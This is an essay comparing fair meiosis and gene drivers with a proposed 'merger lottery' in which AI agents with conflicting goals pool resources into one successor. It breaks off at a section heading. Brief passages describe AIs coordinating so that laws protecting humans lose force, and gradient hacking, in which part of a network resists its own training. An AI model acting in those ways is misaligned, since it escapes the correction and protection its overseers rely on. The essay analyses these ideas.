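# Is fair meiosis a precedent for AI agents that merge their goals by lottery?

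## Fair meiosis and the merger lottery: the two things compared

Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. A body carries two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent, and each egg or sperm receives only one of them. Where the copies differ, they compete for that place, and each usually has an even chance of getting it. Biologists call this fair meiosis, or Mendel's first law, after Gregor Mendel, who inferred it from breeding peas in the nineteenth century. As long as the odds stay even, a gene copy can leave more descendants only if the whole body does, so all the genes in a body share an interest in its success.

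A merger lottery is a proposal from the literature on advanced AI. Some writers expect that AI agents with conflicting goals would lose less by combining into a single successor than by fighting or trading. If their goals can't be blended, the agents could pool all their resources in one successor and let a random draw decide whose goal it pursues. The idea comes from thought experiments about idealised agents.

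In both fair meiosis and the merger lottery, rivals share one vehicle and chance decides between them. How well fair meiosis serves as a precedent depends on the details of both cases and on what the precedent is for.

### One body, two alleles

Genes sit on chromosomes, long strands of DNA that come in matching pairs, one from the mother and one from the father. A place on a chromosome is called a locus, and the variants of a gene that can occur there are its alleles. If a body has allele A at some locus on the chromosome from its mother and allele a at the same locus on the one from its father, geneticists write it as Aa. Other members of the species may be AA or aa. Their two copies match, so it makes no difference which one they pass on.

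The philosopher Samir Okasha (2012), in *Social justice, genomic justice, and the veil of ignorance*, describes how meiosis turns a cell with paired chromosomes into cells with single ones. The cell first copies every chromosome. The maternal and paternal members of each pair then line up, break at the same point and exchange segments, which is called crossing over. The cell then divides twice, producing four gametes (eggs or sperm), each with a single chromosome from every pair. When two gametes fuse at fertilisation, the new organism again has paired chromosomes.

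The even odds apply to each gamete, so any egg or sperm from an Aa body has a one-half chance of carrying A. The odds do not determine how many gametes the body makes, how many of them lead to offspring, or whether the body lives long enough to breed. Those depend on how well the body works, and alleles at many other loci also affect how well it works.

Fair meiosis gives the two alleles in an Aa body a common interest. If the body leaves ten successful gametes, on average five will carry A and five will carry a. If A has some effect on the body that raises the total to twelve, each allele will be in six on average. "Interest" is shorthand here, since alleles have no wishes. As Okasha explains, saying that an outcome is in an allele's interest is a prediction that natural selection would favour an allele that brought it about.

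An allele could also gain by getting into more than half of the gametes, and geneticists call such an allele a driver, or segregation distorter. In Okasha's example, everyone in a population is aa and leaves ten successful gametes. A mutation then produces a driver, A, that also harms the body, so Aa bodies leave nine successful gametes and AA bodies leave eight. Of an Aa body's nine, six carry A and three carry a.

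An aa body makes ten gametes, five for each copy of a. The single A in an Aa body gets into six, so A spreads even though every body that carries it does worse than its neighbours. Under fair meiosis, A would get into only four and a half on average and would become rarer.

Okasha says the population settles at a stable mixture with about 45 percent A, but the paper's figures imply a worse outcome. A copy of A leaves six gametes when its partner is a and four when its partner is another A. A copy of a leaves five when its partner is another a and three when its partner is A. Since A leaves one more gamete than a whatever the partner, it keeps spreading until every body is AA and leaves eight gametes instead of the ten its ancestors left. For the mixture to be stable at 45 percent, AA bodies would have to leave fewer than four. The error doesn't affect the general point that a driver can spread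 at the expense of the body that carries it.

The position of the other genes relative to the driver determines whether they share in its gain or only in the damage. Alleles on different chromosomes go into gametes independently, and crossing over often separates alleles at distant ends of the same chromosome, so these loci are called unlinked. Crossing over seldom separates loci that lie close together, so their alleles tend to be inherited together, and the loci are called linked.

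An allele at a locus unlinked to A gets into half of the gametes whatever happens between A and a, so when the total falls from ten to nine, it loses half a gamete. An allele right beside A on the same chromosome goes with A into the six. Selection therefore favours suppressors at unlinked loci, which restore the even odds, while alleles at linked loci can gain by strengthening the distortion. Most known drivers are pairs of genes at tightly linked loci that work together.

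### Why two AI agents might merge

Decision theorists describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The agent ranks gambles by their average value. A 90 percent chance of something worth 3, with nothing otherwise, is worth 2.7, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed 2.

Two such agents with different utility functions can fight over what they both need, and risk destroying much of it, or they can trade or merge. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, compared trading and merging using the example of corporations. Companies that trade pay to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but introduces agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run an organisation do not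 fully share its aims.

Dai thought the second kind of cost might nearly disappear for AIs. Two AIs could build a third, design it to serve a combination of their goals, and transfer all their information and assets to it. Each would have to check only once, during construction, that the new AI will pursue the agreed combination. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. He also suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent.

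The economist Robin Hanson argued that humans could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied that AIs that can merge their utility functions don't need such laws, which would remove Hanson's reason for thinking humans safe. Dai thought AIs would probably have this ability but did not claim to have shown it.

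The combination that Dai had in mind in 2008 is a weighted-sum merger. If the two utility functions are U₁ and U₂, the successor maximises

w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂,

where the weight w, a number between 0 and 1, is fixed in advance. For many goals this works well. Suppose each agent values its share of some resource by the square root of that share, so that every further bit is worth less to it than the last. With equal weights the successor does best by splitting the resource in half, and each side gets the square root of one half, about 0.71. A coin flip for the whole would be worth only 0.5 to each. Agents like these have no use for a lottery.

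### Paperclips and staples

Two months after the first message, Dai (2008) described two AIs for whom the weighted sum fails, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. One wants to turn the universe into paperclips, the other into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its favoured item, and 0 otherwise.

They can't both succeed, since the two shares would add up to 120 percent. A war might ruin them both. An even split, which looks like the natural compromise, would also fail both, because each would get 50 percent and a utility of zero.

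Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI build a successor that maximizes a weighted sum of their goals, with equal weights. The successor values a universe of paperclips and a universe of staples equally but can't have both, so it puts everything into whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. If it would succeed 95 percent of the time with paperclips and 94 percent with staples, it makes paperclips, and the staple AI has given away all its assets for nothing. The staple AI knows this beforehand, so it refuses to merge on these terms.

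Adjusting the weights doesn't help. With these figures, the successor makes paperclips if the weight on the paperclip goal is above roughly 0.497 and staples if it is below, so changing the weights only changes which side refuses. At exactly the tipping point, the successor is indifferent and could toss a coin, but its utility function gives it no reason to, and the slightest news about either goal would break the tie.

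Dai attributed the problem to the averaging rule. A coin flip between two outcomes has a value halfway between theirs, so it can never be worth more than the better of the two. On the successor's scale, where either success counts as one unit, paperclips are worth 0.95 and a fair flip between the goals is worth 0.945, so the successor would turn the flip down. But each of the original AIs will agree to merge only if its goal has a chance close to one half. Dai concluded that two agents who are rational by the standard theory may refuse to merge into a rational agent but agree to merge into an "irrational" one.

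In a later online discussion of the example, a reader replying to Dai proposed a solution that they thought worked in general. In this merger lottery, both AIs hand over their power and then flip a coin they both trust. The new AI is created only after the flip, and it maximises just one of the two utility functions. It is an ordinary maximiser, and the randomness is in the agreement that produced it. The order matters because once the coin has landed, the loser has nothing to gain by keeping the agreement.

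The table compares the options, using the illustrative success rates of 95 and 94 percent from above. The odds for the war are also invented. Each AI gets its way 40 percent of the time, and both lose in the remaining 20 percent.

| Arrangement | Chance that the paperclip AI reaches its goal | Chance that the staple AI reaches its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Even split of the universe | 0% | 0% |
| War | 40% | 40% |
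| Weighted-sum merger, equal weights | 95% | 0% |
| Merger lottery, fair coin | 47.5% | 47% |

Only the lottery leaves both AIs better off than war would. Even odds suit this case because the two are equally strong. An AI that expected to win a war could hold out for better odds.

Dai's argument that the weaker party would refuse the merger depends on the chances of success being known beforehand. If neither AI could tell which goal was easier, each might put its chance of being favoured at about a half. The weighted-sum merger would then already be a lottery, with the AIs' ignorance taking the place of a coin toss.

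Dai added a second case, in which the AIs want the same thing but disagree about the facts. They find a safe with a combination lock, and it costs a dollar to try a combination. Each values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90 percent sure of its own guess, but the guesses differ. If they don't merge, each tries its own guess, which it expects to be worth 2.7. A successor that averages their beliefs gives each guess a 45 percent chance, values a try at 1.35, and so doesn't try either. Both AIs would therefore rather not merge. Fair meiosis has no equivalent problem, because alleles have no beliefs to average, so the comparison with genes applies only to conflicts of goals.

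For those, the parts match up fairly well. The successor corresponds to the body, the two goals to the alleles A and a, and the coin toss to the division of chromosomes. But the draws happen at different times. A body does its work first, and the draw follows, once for every gamete. If an Aa parent leaves ten successful gametes, the chance that all ten carry the same allele is about one in five hundred, so both alleles nearly always reach some offspring. The two AIs draw once, at the start, and the successor then pursues only the winning goal.

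### Three meanings of "precedent"

Someone who calls fair meiosis a precedent for the merger lottery may mean only that it shows chance can settle a conflict between rivals, and that the rivals can go on contributing to a common enterprise. One real example is enough to show this. The dispute is then over whether fair meiosis is such an example, which depends on whether alleles are rivals in a sense that also applies to agents with goals.

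The claim may instead be a forecast, with fair meiosis as evidence that AI agents are likely to settle their conflicts by lot. This requires much more, because either whatever made meiosis fair must also act on AI agents, or something else must lead them to use lotteries. The number of species with fair meiosis adds little evidence if it results in every case from a cause that AI agents lack.

Meiosis could also be a design to copy. An engineer who wanted AI mergers to go peacefully could study how genomes keep the odds even and borrow the method, whether or not AI agents would ever arrive at it unaided. For this purpose, how meiosis evolved matters less than how it works and whether a merger between AIs could include mechanisms that do the same job.

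A case can be a precedent in one of these senses but not in another. For example, birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, but their flapping wings were a poor model for the aeroplane.

Genomes and AI agents differ in three ways that matter to this comparison. First, alleles don't bargain or foresee anything, whereas the paperclip and staple AIs would accept a coin flip because they can predict what the alternatives would lead to. Second, the even odds of meiosis evolved by natural selection over many generations, while those of a merger lottery would come from an agreement. Third, the alleles in a body can reach the next generation only through that body, but two AI agents start with their own resources and may be able to succeed without merging.

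## The case that fair meiosis is a precedent

People who don't know which place they will have in a group have a selfish reason to care about every place in it. Philosophers say that people who choose in this position are behind a veil of ignorance. The best case for the precedent is that fair meiosis puts gene copies behind such a veil, and simple arithmetic can show how this affects their interests. If so, chance was aligning the interests of rival gene copies long before anyone proposed using it for AI agents.

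### Harsanyi's impartial observer

The economist John Harsanyi made the argument for human societies in two papers, in 1953 and 1955. He imagined an observer who must rank several ways of organising a society before learning which of its members she will be. She has an equal chance of becoming each member, and would take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi assumed that she treats her future as a gamble and ranks the options by their average value.

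Suppose the society has two members. Under one arrangement their levels of welfare are 10 and 2, and under another they are 5 and 5. The observer values the first arrangement at 6 and the second at 5, so she picks the first. In a society of n people, she gives an arrangement x the value

(u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)) / n,

where u₁(x) is the first person's welfare under x, and so on. Harsanyi concluded that a just society maximises average welfare, which is a form of utilitarianism. The philosopher John Rawls, who made the veil of ignorance famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought that the chooser would look only at the worst-off member, and so would take the 5 and 5.

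With two members, Harsanyi's average ranks outcomes exactly as a weighted-sum merger with equal weights does, so his argument doesn't by itself recommend a lottery. On the earlier figures, an observer with an even chance of being the paperclip AI or the staple AI would choose a successor that makes paperclips over one chosen by a coin flip, because the first gives the two AIs an average chance of success of 47.5 percent and the second gives them 47.25 percent.

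According to *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2010), Harsanyi argued that a real lottery would be superfluous because we can already think of every child as having had an equal chance of being anyone. His veil is a thought experiment, whereas meiosis involves an actual draw for every gamete.

### Two alleles behind the veil

Okasha (2012) adapted Harsanyi's model to a single body with alleles A and a at one locus. The alleles replace the members of society, and lists of the successful gametes that the body leaves replace social arrangements. For example, the list "Aa" means two gametes, the first carrying A and the second carrying a. An allele's welfare is the number of its copies on the list, and the body's welfare is the total number of gametes.

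If the body leaves two gametes, there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Copies of A | Copies of a | Total gametes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Aa | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| aA | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| aa | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average under fair meiosis | 1 | 1 | 2 |

As long as any of the four outcomes could be brought about at will, the alleles have opposite interests. AA is the best outcome for A and the worst for a, and aa is the reverse. Their interests also differ from the body's. A does better in Aa, where it leaves one copy, than in aaa, where it leaves none, even though the body leaves an extra gamete in aaa.

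Fair meiosis gives each of the four outcomes a probability of one quarter. The average number of copies of A is then

¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 1.

The sum for a has the same terms in the opposite order and also comes to 1. Each allele would average half a copy with one gamete and one and a half copies with three. The average is always half the number of gametes, so either allele can do better only if the body leaves more of them. Under fair meiosis, the possibilities therefore have the same ranking for both alleles as for the body.

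Uneven odds destroy this agreement. If A had a three-quarters chance of entering each gamete, two gametes would carry one and a half copies of it on average, as many as three would under fair meiosis. A would therefore gain from raising its odds this far as long as the resulting damage reduced the body's gametes by less than a third.

Okasha's Proposition 1 connects this with Harsanyi by stating that two ways of ranking the outcomes always give the same ranking. In one, an impartial observer considers each outcome with an even chance of being A or a. In the other, an allele considers each outcome as if fair meiosis would decide which alleles the gametes carry, so that only the number of gametes is known.

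The outcome AAa shows why. Harsanyi's observer has an even chance of being A, with two copies, or a, with one, so she values the outcome at one and a half. For an allele behind the veil of meiosis, AAa is just one of the eight ways in which three gametes could turn out, and its average over the eight is also one and a half. In general, if a body leaves N gametes and k of them carry A, the observer's value is

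½ × k + ½ × (N − k) = N/2,

and each allele's average under fair meiosis is N/2 as well.

The proof is short, but it makes a difference to the comparison with AI. Harsanyi's observer knows what happens to everyone and doesn't know who she is. An allele in the model has a fixed identity, and chance decides what happens to it. The two kinds of uncertainty produce the same ranking, so rivals can have a common interest without anyone having to forget or set aside their own identity. A staple AI that entered a merger lottery would know perfectly well that it wanted staples. Its position would be like that of an allele, and it would not have to imagine being the paperclip AI. (Okasha notes that a single coin flip for all the gametes would align the alleles too, which matters because the AIs would draw only once.)

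Before Okasha, the biologist Mark Ridley discussed the connection between meiosis and the veil of ignorance at length in *Mendel's Demon* (2000), using Rawls's version. Okasha thinks Harsanyi's fits better, and the arithmetic supports this. However many gametes a body leaves, the worst outcome for an allele under fair meiosis is to be in none of them. Ten gametes are therefore no better for it than two by Rawls's worst-case standard, but they are better by Harsanyi's average, which gives the allele a stake in the body's success.

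### Counting copies instead of utilities

The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had not established utilitarianism in the ordinary sense, and Weymark (1991) developed the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. The dispute is about the numbers that Harsanyi averages, which come from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem shows that if someone's preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways, outcomes can be assigned numbers, called utilities, so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility. In this theory the numbers only describe the preferences, and other numbers can describe the same preferences equally well.

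Suppose one arrangement gives two people utilities of 5 and 5, and another gives them 9 and 0. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so the first arrangement ranks higher. If we replace each person's value for every outcome and every gamble with its square, both people still rank everything the same way, because larger positive numbers have larger squares. But the averages are now 25 and 40.5, so the second arrangement ranks higher. Harsanyi needed a reason to use the original numbers instead of their squares, and on Okasha's account he gave none. He also needed a way to compare one person's utility with another's, which the theorem doesn't provide.

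Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, summarized the objection: the theory yields only an ordering, while utilitarianism needs numbers whose differences are also meaningful. He accepted that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but did not accept that this saved Harsanyi's argument. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, has since defended Harsanyi, partly by questioning whether "well-being" ever had a precise quantitative meaning of its own.

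One way to repair the argument is to start from well-being, measured on a scale that all people share, instead of from preferences. Weymark showed that Harsanyi's conclusion then follows, but only if we also assume that the well-being in a gamble equals the average well-being of its possible results. He found this assumption hard to justify.

Okasha argues that genes avoid both problems. In his model, an allele's fitness is the number of its copies in the next generation. A copy of A counts the same as a copy of a, so nobody has to find a common scale. The model also derives an allele's "preferences" from its fitness, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory derives utilities from preferences.

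The reason for averaging is natural selection. In a very large population, an allele that leaves more copies on average will spread at the expense of one that leaves fewer, provided that each body's luck is independent of the others'. Suppose that each carrier of an allele leaves either one copy or three, with equal chances. If chance decides separately for each carrier, the number of copies reliably doubles every generation. If a single event such as the weather decides for all carriers at once, the average is a poor guide, because one good generation and one bad one triple the number of copies, while two average generations would quadruple it. Meiosis meets the independence condition because the draw in one body does not affect the draw in another.

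Harsanyi's argument therefore works better for genes than for the people he had in mind. This supports treating meiosis as a real example of the principle, but AI agents with utility functions are more like the people, because there is no natural count by which a universe of paperclips and a universe of staples are worth the same.

### What it means for a gene to prefer something

Alleles don't make choices, so A and a never compared lotteries or agreed to fair meiosis. Critics can fairly ask how far the idea of a veil of ignorance applies when there is nobody behind it to choose.

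Okasha replies that an allele's "preference", like its "interest", is shorthand for what natural selection would favour. Statements about an allele's preference describe what would spread, and their truth doesn't depend on anyone describing genes as if they made choices.

This is a good answer for the narrowest version of the precedent, which holds only that a fair draw can give rivals a common interest. We can tell whether an allele gains from a stronger heart or a longer life by counting its copies, and the count doesn't depend on anything being aware of it. The answer is less useful for forecasting what AI agents will do. It explains what alleles gain once the odds are even, but each allele would do better with odds tilted in its favor, so we need another explanation for why agents would accept even odds. Critics have also often questioned whether biologists should treat genes as agents,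 a way of thinking that the philosopher Elliott Sober called the "heuristic of personification".

### Ignorance among animals

The biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann think a veil of ignorance has this effect elsewhere in nature too, so meiosis may be more than a curiosity. In *The veil of ignorance can favour biological cooperation* (2013), they argue that ignorance can help cooperation to evolve by limiting selfishness. They distinguish ignorance of relatedness, where an animal can't tell closer kin from more distant kin, from ignorance of role or pay-off, where an animal can't tell how it will fare.

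Honeybee workers are an example of relatives that don't know how closely related they are. A queen mates with many males, so the workers in a hive may have 17 or 20 fathers, and most are half-sisters. More of a worker's genes would be passed on if she helped a full sister become the next queen. But bees recognise one another by scents that rub off as they feed and groom, and the whole hive smells much the same. As Queller explains in Washington University in St. Louis' *Ignorance is sometimes bliss* (2013), workers that can't tell full sisters from half-sisters go out foraging instead of loitering near the queen cells.

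Genes can come into conflict when they carry information about which parent they came from. Some genes in a mouse embryo carry this information as chemical marks. A litter can have several fathers, so genes from the father gain if the embryo takes more from the mother at the expense of the other pups, while genes from the mother gain if all her young survive. Many of the marked genes affect growth, and those from the two parents push it in opposite directions.

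The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* is a closer parallel to a merger than alleles are, because its cells live as separate individuals before they gather into a common body. Some then become a stalk and die without passing on their genes. When they gather, the amoebas may have no information about how they compare with the others, and so about how likely they are to end up in the stalk.

Queller doesn't claim that ignorance always produces fairness, or that it evolved to do so. The bees' shared scent may have arisen for some other reason and persisted because it helped the colony. He also describes a case in which ignorance benefits a parasite. Slave-making ants steal pupae from other nests, and the young ants that emerge learn the smell of the colony that took them and work for it as if it were their own.

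*A veil of ignorance can promote fairness in a mammal society* (Marshall, Johnstone and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment on wild banded mongooses in Uganda. It tested whether ignorance of kinship could make animals treat one another's young more equally. About five females in a group give birth in the same den, usually on the same morning, and they suckle the pups without apparent discrimination. About a month later, each pup pairs up with an adult escort, which feeds and protects it.

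The researchers first worked out what selection would favour. Mothers who could recognise their own pups would each look after their own. Mothers who couldn't, and were in similar condition, would both do best by raising the larger pup. But if one of these mothers was in much better condition, and gave up much less by providing care, both would do better on average if she took the smaller pup, which might be either mother's.

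To create such differences, the team fed half the pregnant females in each of seven groups about 50 grams of cooked egg a day and gave the other half nothing. The experiment included 34 communal litters, with 101 pregnancies among fed females and 97 among unfed ones. Pups born to fed mothers weighed an estimated 165 grams at birth, and those born to unfed mothers weighed 142 grams.

After the pups left the den, the fed mothers gave more care to the unfed mothers' pups than to their own. The unfed mothers showed no preference. The smaller pups caught up, and at two to three months they averaged 421 grams, compared with 414 grams for the other pups. The team found no significant difference in survival to one year.

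Kinship is an unlikely explanation. In the team's model, mothers who could recognise their own young would agree to exchange pups like this only if their relatedness to each other was about 0.7 or higher, which is closer than a mother is to her own offspring. The median relatedness among the females was 0.24.

The experiment didn't include mothers who could tell which pups were theirs, so the evidence that ignorance caused the result is indirect. It rests on the model and on rarer cases in which females kill other females' pups, such as when births happen at different times. Ignorance also doesn't always reduce inequality among mongooses. In natural litters the larger pups get more escorting, which Marshall and colleagues attribute to smaller differences in condition between the mothers. The levelling appeared when feeding had made some mothers much better able to help than others.

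Faria and Gardner (2020), in *Does kin discrimination promote cooperation?*, directly challenged the general claim that ignorance of kinship promotes cooperation. They compared a population of animals that adjust their cooperation to how closely related their group is against a population that can't tell and always cooperates to the same degree. Which population cooperates more depends on the curve of the favoured level of cooperation against relatedness.

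In their example, groups share a resource, and less cooperative members get a larger share of what the group produces. If r is the relatedness within a group, from 0 to 1, selection favours a level of cooperation of

r / (r + β(1 − r)),

where β measures how heavily an individual pays for being more cooperative than its companions. Half the groups have a relatedness of 0.2 and half have 0.8, so animals that can't tell behave as if it were 0.5 everywhere. The formula gives these results.

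| Cost of cooperating (β) | Cooperation when animals can't tell | Average cooperation when they can |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Ignorance raises cooperation in the first row, makes no difference in the second and lowers it in the third. Faria and Gardner found no theoretical reason to expect one shape of curve more often than the others.

Their result doesn't affect Okasha's, which follows from the even odds whatever the shape of that curve. But it does mean that supporters of the precedent can't argue that ignorance generally makes rivals cooperate, with meiosis as one instance and an AI merger as another. They have to show that a fair draw for a share in a common product, which works in meiosis, would also work for AI agents.

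### Veils by design

No one designed the veils in these animals, but *Ignorance breeds fairness*, a post about the mongoose study, points out that people can build veils on purpose. Several writers have proposed veils for artificial systems or drawn design ideas from meiosis. None of these sources, including Okasha and the biologists, discusses AI agents that merge, so going from meiosis to merger lotteries goes beyond what they claim.

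*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) applies the veil of ignorance to artificial agents, though it takes the idea from Rawls and Harsanyi, not from genetics. In one example, a programmer has to write instructions for a fleet of self-driving taxis before knowing where each taxi will start or what type it will be. If every taxi has the same chance of ending up in each situation, the problem is symmetric at that stage, even though the taxis and the streets are not all alike. But the taxis are a team with a common goal, so there is no conflict of goals for the veil to resolve.

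A proposal for elections comes closer to treating meiosis as a design to copy. In *Meiosis solved the problem of gerrymandering*, Ågren, Haig and McCoy (2022) want to stop politicians from drawing voting districts to suit themselves. Their example is an imaginary state with 50 precincts and five seats, where 60 percent of voters favour the purple party and 40 percent the green. Depending on where the boundaries run, purple can win all five seats, three, or only two.

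They propose having an algorithm redraw the boundaries at random for every election. In Texas, for example, it would scatter 36 points across the state, placing more where more people live, and draw a district of equal population around each. No party could then rely on a favourable map for long. Representatives who couldn't predict their next voters would also have a reason to support policies popular beyond their current districts, much as an allele under fair meiosis benefits from whatever helps the whole body.

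This proposal applies the idea to agents who plan ahead rather than to genes, which makes it more relevant to AI than the animal cases. But the paper does not model how it would perform against the alternatives. It acknowledges that frequent redrawing could confuse voters, weaken local campaigns and push out representatives who know their districts well. It also reports that Canada practically ended gerrymandering in the 1960s by handing redistricting to independent bodies, with no random draw. And since the random draw would be a rule of the electoral system, the proposal doesn't show that rivals would agree among themselves to adopt one.

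In *Genes did misalignment first*, Holly Elmore (2025), who trained as an evolutionary biologist, compares natural selection with gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal settings to reduce its errors. She describes meiosis as a form of genetic government. A body is a public good that all its genes help to make. Meiosis gives genes fair odds of being passed on and shuffles their partners, which leaves them few ways to benefit except by making a good body.

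Elmore compares a driver to gradient hacking, in which part of a network manipulates or resists its own training. For example, a group of connections might persist because it could avoid updates, whether or not it helped with the task. She calls the comparison speculative and points out that gradient descent has no direct counterpart to recombination, the shuffling of genes between chromosomes, which she considers the main way genomes keep genes aligned. Two readers suggested dropout as a counterpart. This training method switches off random parts of a network at each step, which might make it harder for a gradient-hacking part to work reliably.

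Of these writers, Elmore comes closest to discussing AI agents with conflicting goals, but she describes conflict within a single network during training. The parts of a network have no resources of their own to pool and can't refuse to take part.

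## The case that it is not: selection is not deliberation

Fair meiosis arose without any agreement among alleles, but AI agents would have to agree to a merger lottery. Critics of the precedent think this difference matters more than the arithmetic. If similar outcomes would have different causes in the two cases, fair meiosis is poor evidence that AI agents will merge their goals by lottery.

### What a rational zebra would choose

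Biologists often predict what selection will favour by imagining that an organism or a gene can choose. A zebra that wanted as many descendants as possible would choose to run fast, because lions catch the slow ones, and selection does favour fast zebras. Sober named this habit the heuristic of personification. In *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, Okasha and Martens (2016) state it as a rule that selection favours a trait exactly when a rational individual trying to maximise its fitness would choose it. If the rule had no exceptions, supporters of the precedent could apply it in reverse: since selection favoured fair meiosis, rational agents in the position of alleles would have chosen it.

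Sober argued in *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution* (1998) that the rule has exceptions. One of his examples is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can help the other. Suppose that helping lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. Each player then ends up 1 better off by not helping, whatever the partner does. Two rational players therefore get nothing, although each would have got 2 if both had helped.

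Selection can give a different result if helpers tend to meet helpers. Biologists measure this tendency by r, the chance that a helper's partner is a helper minus the chance that a non-helper's partner is. Suppose half the population are helpers and r is one half. Then 75 percent of helpers have a helper as a partner, but only 25 percent of non-helpers do. If receiving help adds 3 and giving it subtracts 1, helpers average 0.75 × 3 − 1 = 1.25 and non-helpers average 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so helping spreads. In general, helping spreads when r times the partner's benefit exceeds the helper's loss, which is known as Hamilton's rule.

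The two answers differ because an animal inherits its type rather than choosing it, and it often lives among relatives who have inherited the same one. A rational player doesn't get a more helpful partner by deciding to help.

Sober's conclusion depends on the dominance principle, that a player should take an option that does better whatever the other player does. Some decision theorists reject this principle when a player's own choice is evidence about the other's. A player who reasoned as they do would compare the options using the same calculation that determines which trait selection favors, and so would help.

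The philosopher Johannes Martens replied in 2011 that the heuristic predicts well wherever cooperation can evolve. Okasha and Martens later showed that changing the imagined player's goal is one way to bring rational choice into line with selection. Their player values its own payoff plus r times its partner's. With the numbers above, this changes the game as follows.

| | Partner helps | Partner doesn't help |
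|---|---|---|
| Own payoff from helping | 2 | −1 |
| Own payoff from not helping | 3 | 0 |
| Own payoff plus half of partner's, from helping | 3 | 0.5 |
| Own payoff plus half of partner's, from not helping | 2.5 | 0 |

In the last two rows, helping is better by half a unit whatever the partner does. The averages, 1.25 and 0.75, also differ by half a unit, so rational choice and natural selection now both favor helping.

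The repair works neatly when costs and benefits simply add up, but Okasha and Martens found that it gets more complex when two helpers together produce more or less than the sum of their efforts. Martens has also advised against using the method where one party manipulates or coerces another. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, varied Okasha and Martens's games and concluded that there is probably no single quantity that evolved individuals always act as if they were maximising.

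Even where the repair succeeds, it doesn't support the precedent. The imagined player whose choices match the results of selection values its partner's success half as much as its own. The staple AI gives paperclips no weight, so its payoffs are like those in the first two rows. Biologists can choose the imagined player's goal to fit what evolved, but an AI agent already has a goal, and we want to know what it would accept given that goal.

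### Ten rounds of the same game

Sober also considered the repeated dilemma, where the same players meet several times. Each player can then reward or punish the other's earlier moves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. In an earlier paper, *Stable Cooperation in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, Sober had asked when self-interest favours cooperation, both for rational deliberators and for creatures whose behaviour is fixed by selection.

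Suppose two rational players know there will be exactly ten rounds, and each knows that the other is rational and knows this too. Neither helps in the tenth round, because there are no later rounds in which helping could be rewarded. Nothing that happens in the ninth round can change this, so neither helps then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never help each other.

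The argument requires players to be very sure of how the other will play and when the game will end. A commenter in the online discussion *How do we really escape prisoners dilemmas* pointed out that it fails if a player thinks there is even a tiny chance that the other will cooperate at the end. And if every round has a 90 percent chance of leading to another, the players don't know which round will be the last, so they can't reason back from it.

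Selection doesn't reason back from anything. It acts on whatever strategies are present. Suppose that some animals never help, while the rest play tit for tat, which means helping in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. With the payoffs from before, two tit-for-tat players get 20 each over ten rounds, and two animals that never help get 0. When the types meet, tit for tat loses 1 in the first round and the other type gains 3. If p is the share of tit for tat and animals pair up at random, the averages are

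tit for tat: 20p − (1 − p) = 21p − 1

never help: 3p.

Tit for tat does better once p is above one in eighteen. It can then take over, even though rational players with full knowledge of the game would never help.

A mutant could still undo this. An animal that played tit for tat for nine rounds and then stopped helping would score 21 against ordinary tit for tat, so it would spread. Another mutant that stopped one round earlier could then replace it, and so on. Selection would repeat the steps of the rational argument, but only over many generations and only if each mutant happened to arise.

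Martens set the repeated game aside in his 2011 reply, so the reply doesn't resolve this difference between selection and reasoning. The heuristic still works well for predicting which traits will spread, if the biologist chooses the payoffs carefully. But we can't use it to infer from a rule's spread that agents with their own goals would choose that rule.

### A rule that one party would refuse

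Selection for fair meiosis depends on how alleles have done on average across a great many past bodies, and none of the alleles has to understand the rule. An agreement, by contrast, requires parties who expect, before the draw, to do better with it than without it.

The driver in Okasha's example would do worse under even odds, so it would reject fair meiosis if it could choose. But a suppressor can still spread and restore even odds. If one of two AI agents expected more from a war than from a fair merger lottery, it could refuse the lottery, which would prevent it from taking place.

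Selection can also fail to produce rules that everyone would agree to. In the ten-round game, tit for tat dies out if it starts at less than one in eighteen of the population. Yet any two animals that never help would gain 20 each by switching together. Selection can't produce a joint change, because each mutant has to do well in the population where it first appears. Two agents who could talk and rely on each other's word might make the change at once.

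The spread of fair meiosis therefore shows that even odds can be stable under selection, but not that rivals would agree to them. Likewise, if nothing like a merger lottery had ever evolved, that would be little reason to think AI agents couldn't agree on one.

The cases also differ in the number of draws. An allele can fail to be passed on from one body and still survive, because the same draw takes place in thousands of others. The staple AI has only one draw, so it has to decide beforehand whether the risk is worth taking.

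### How equal shares can evolve

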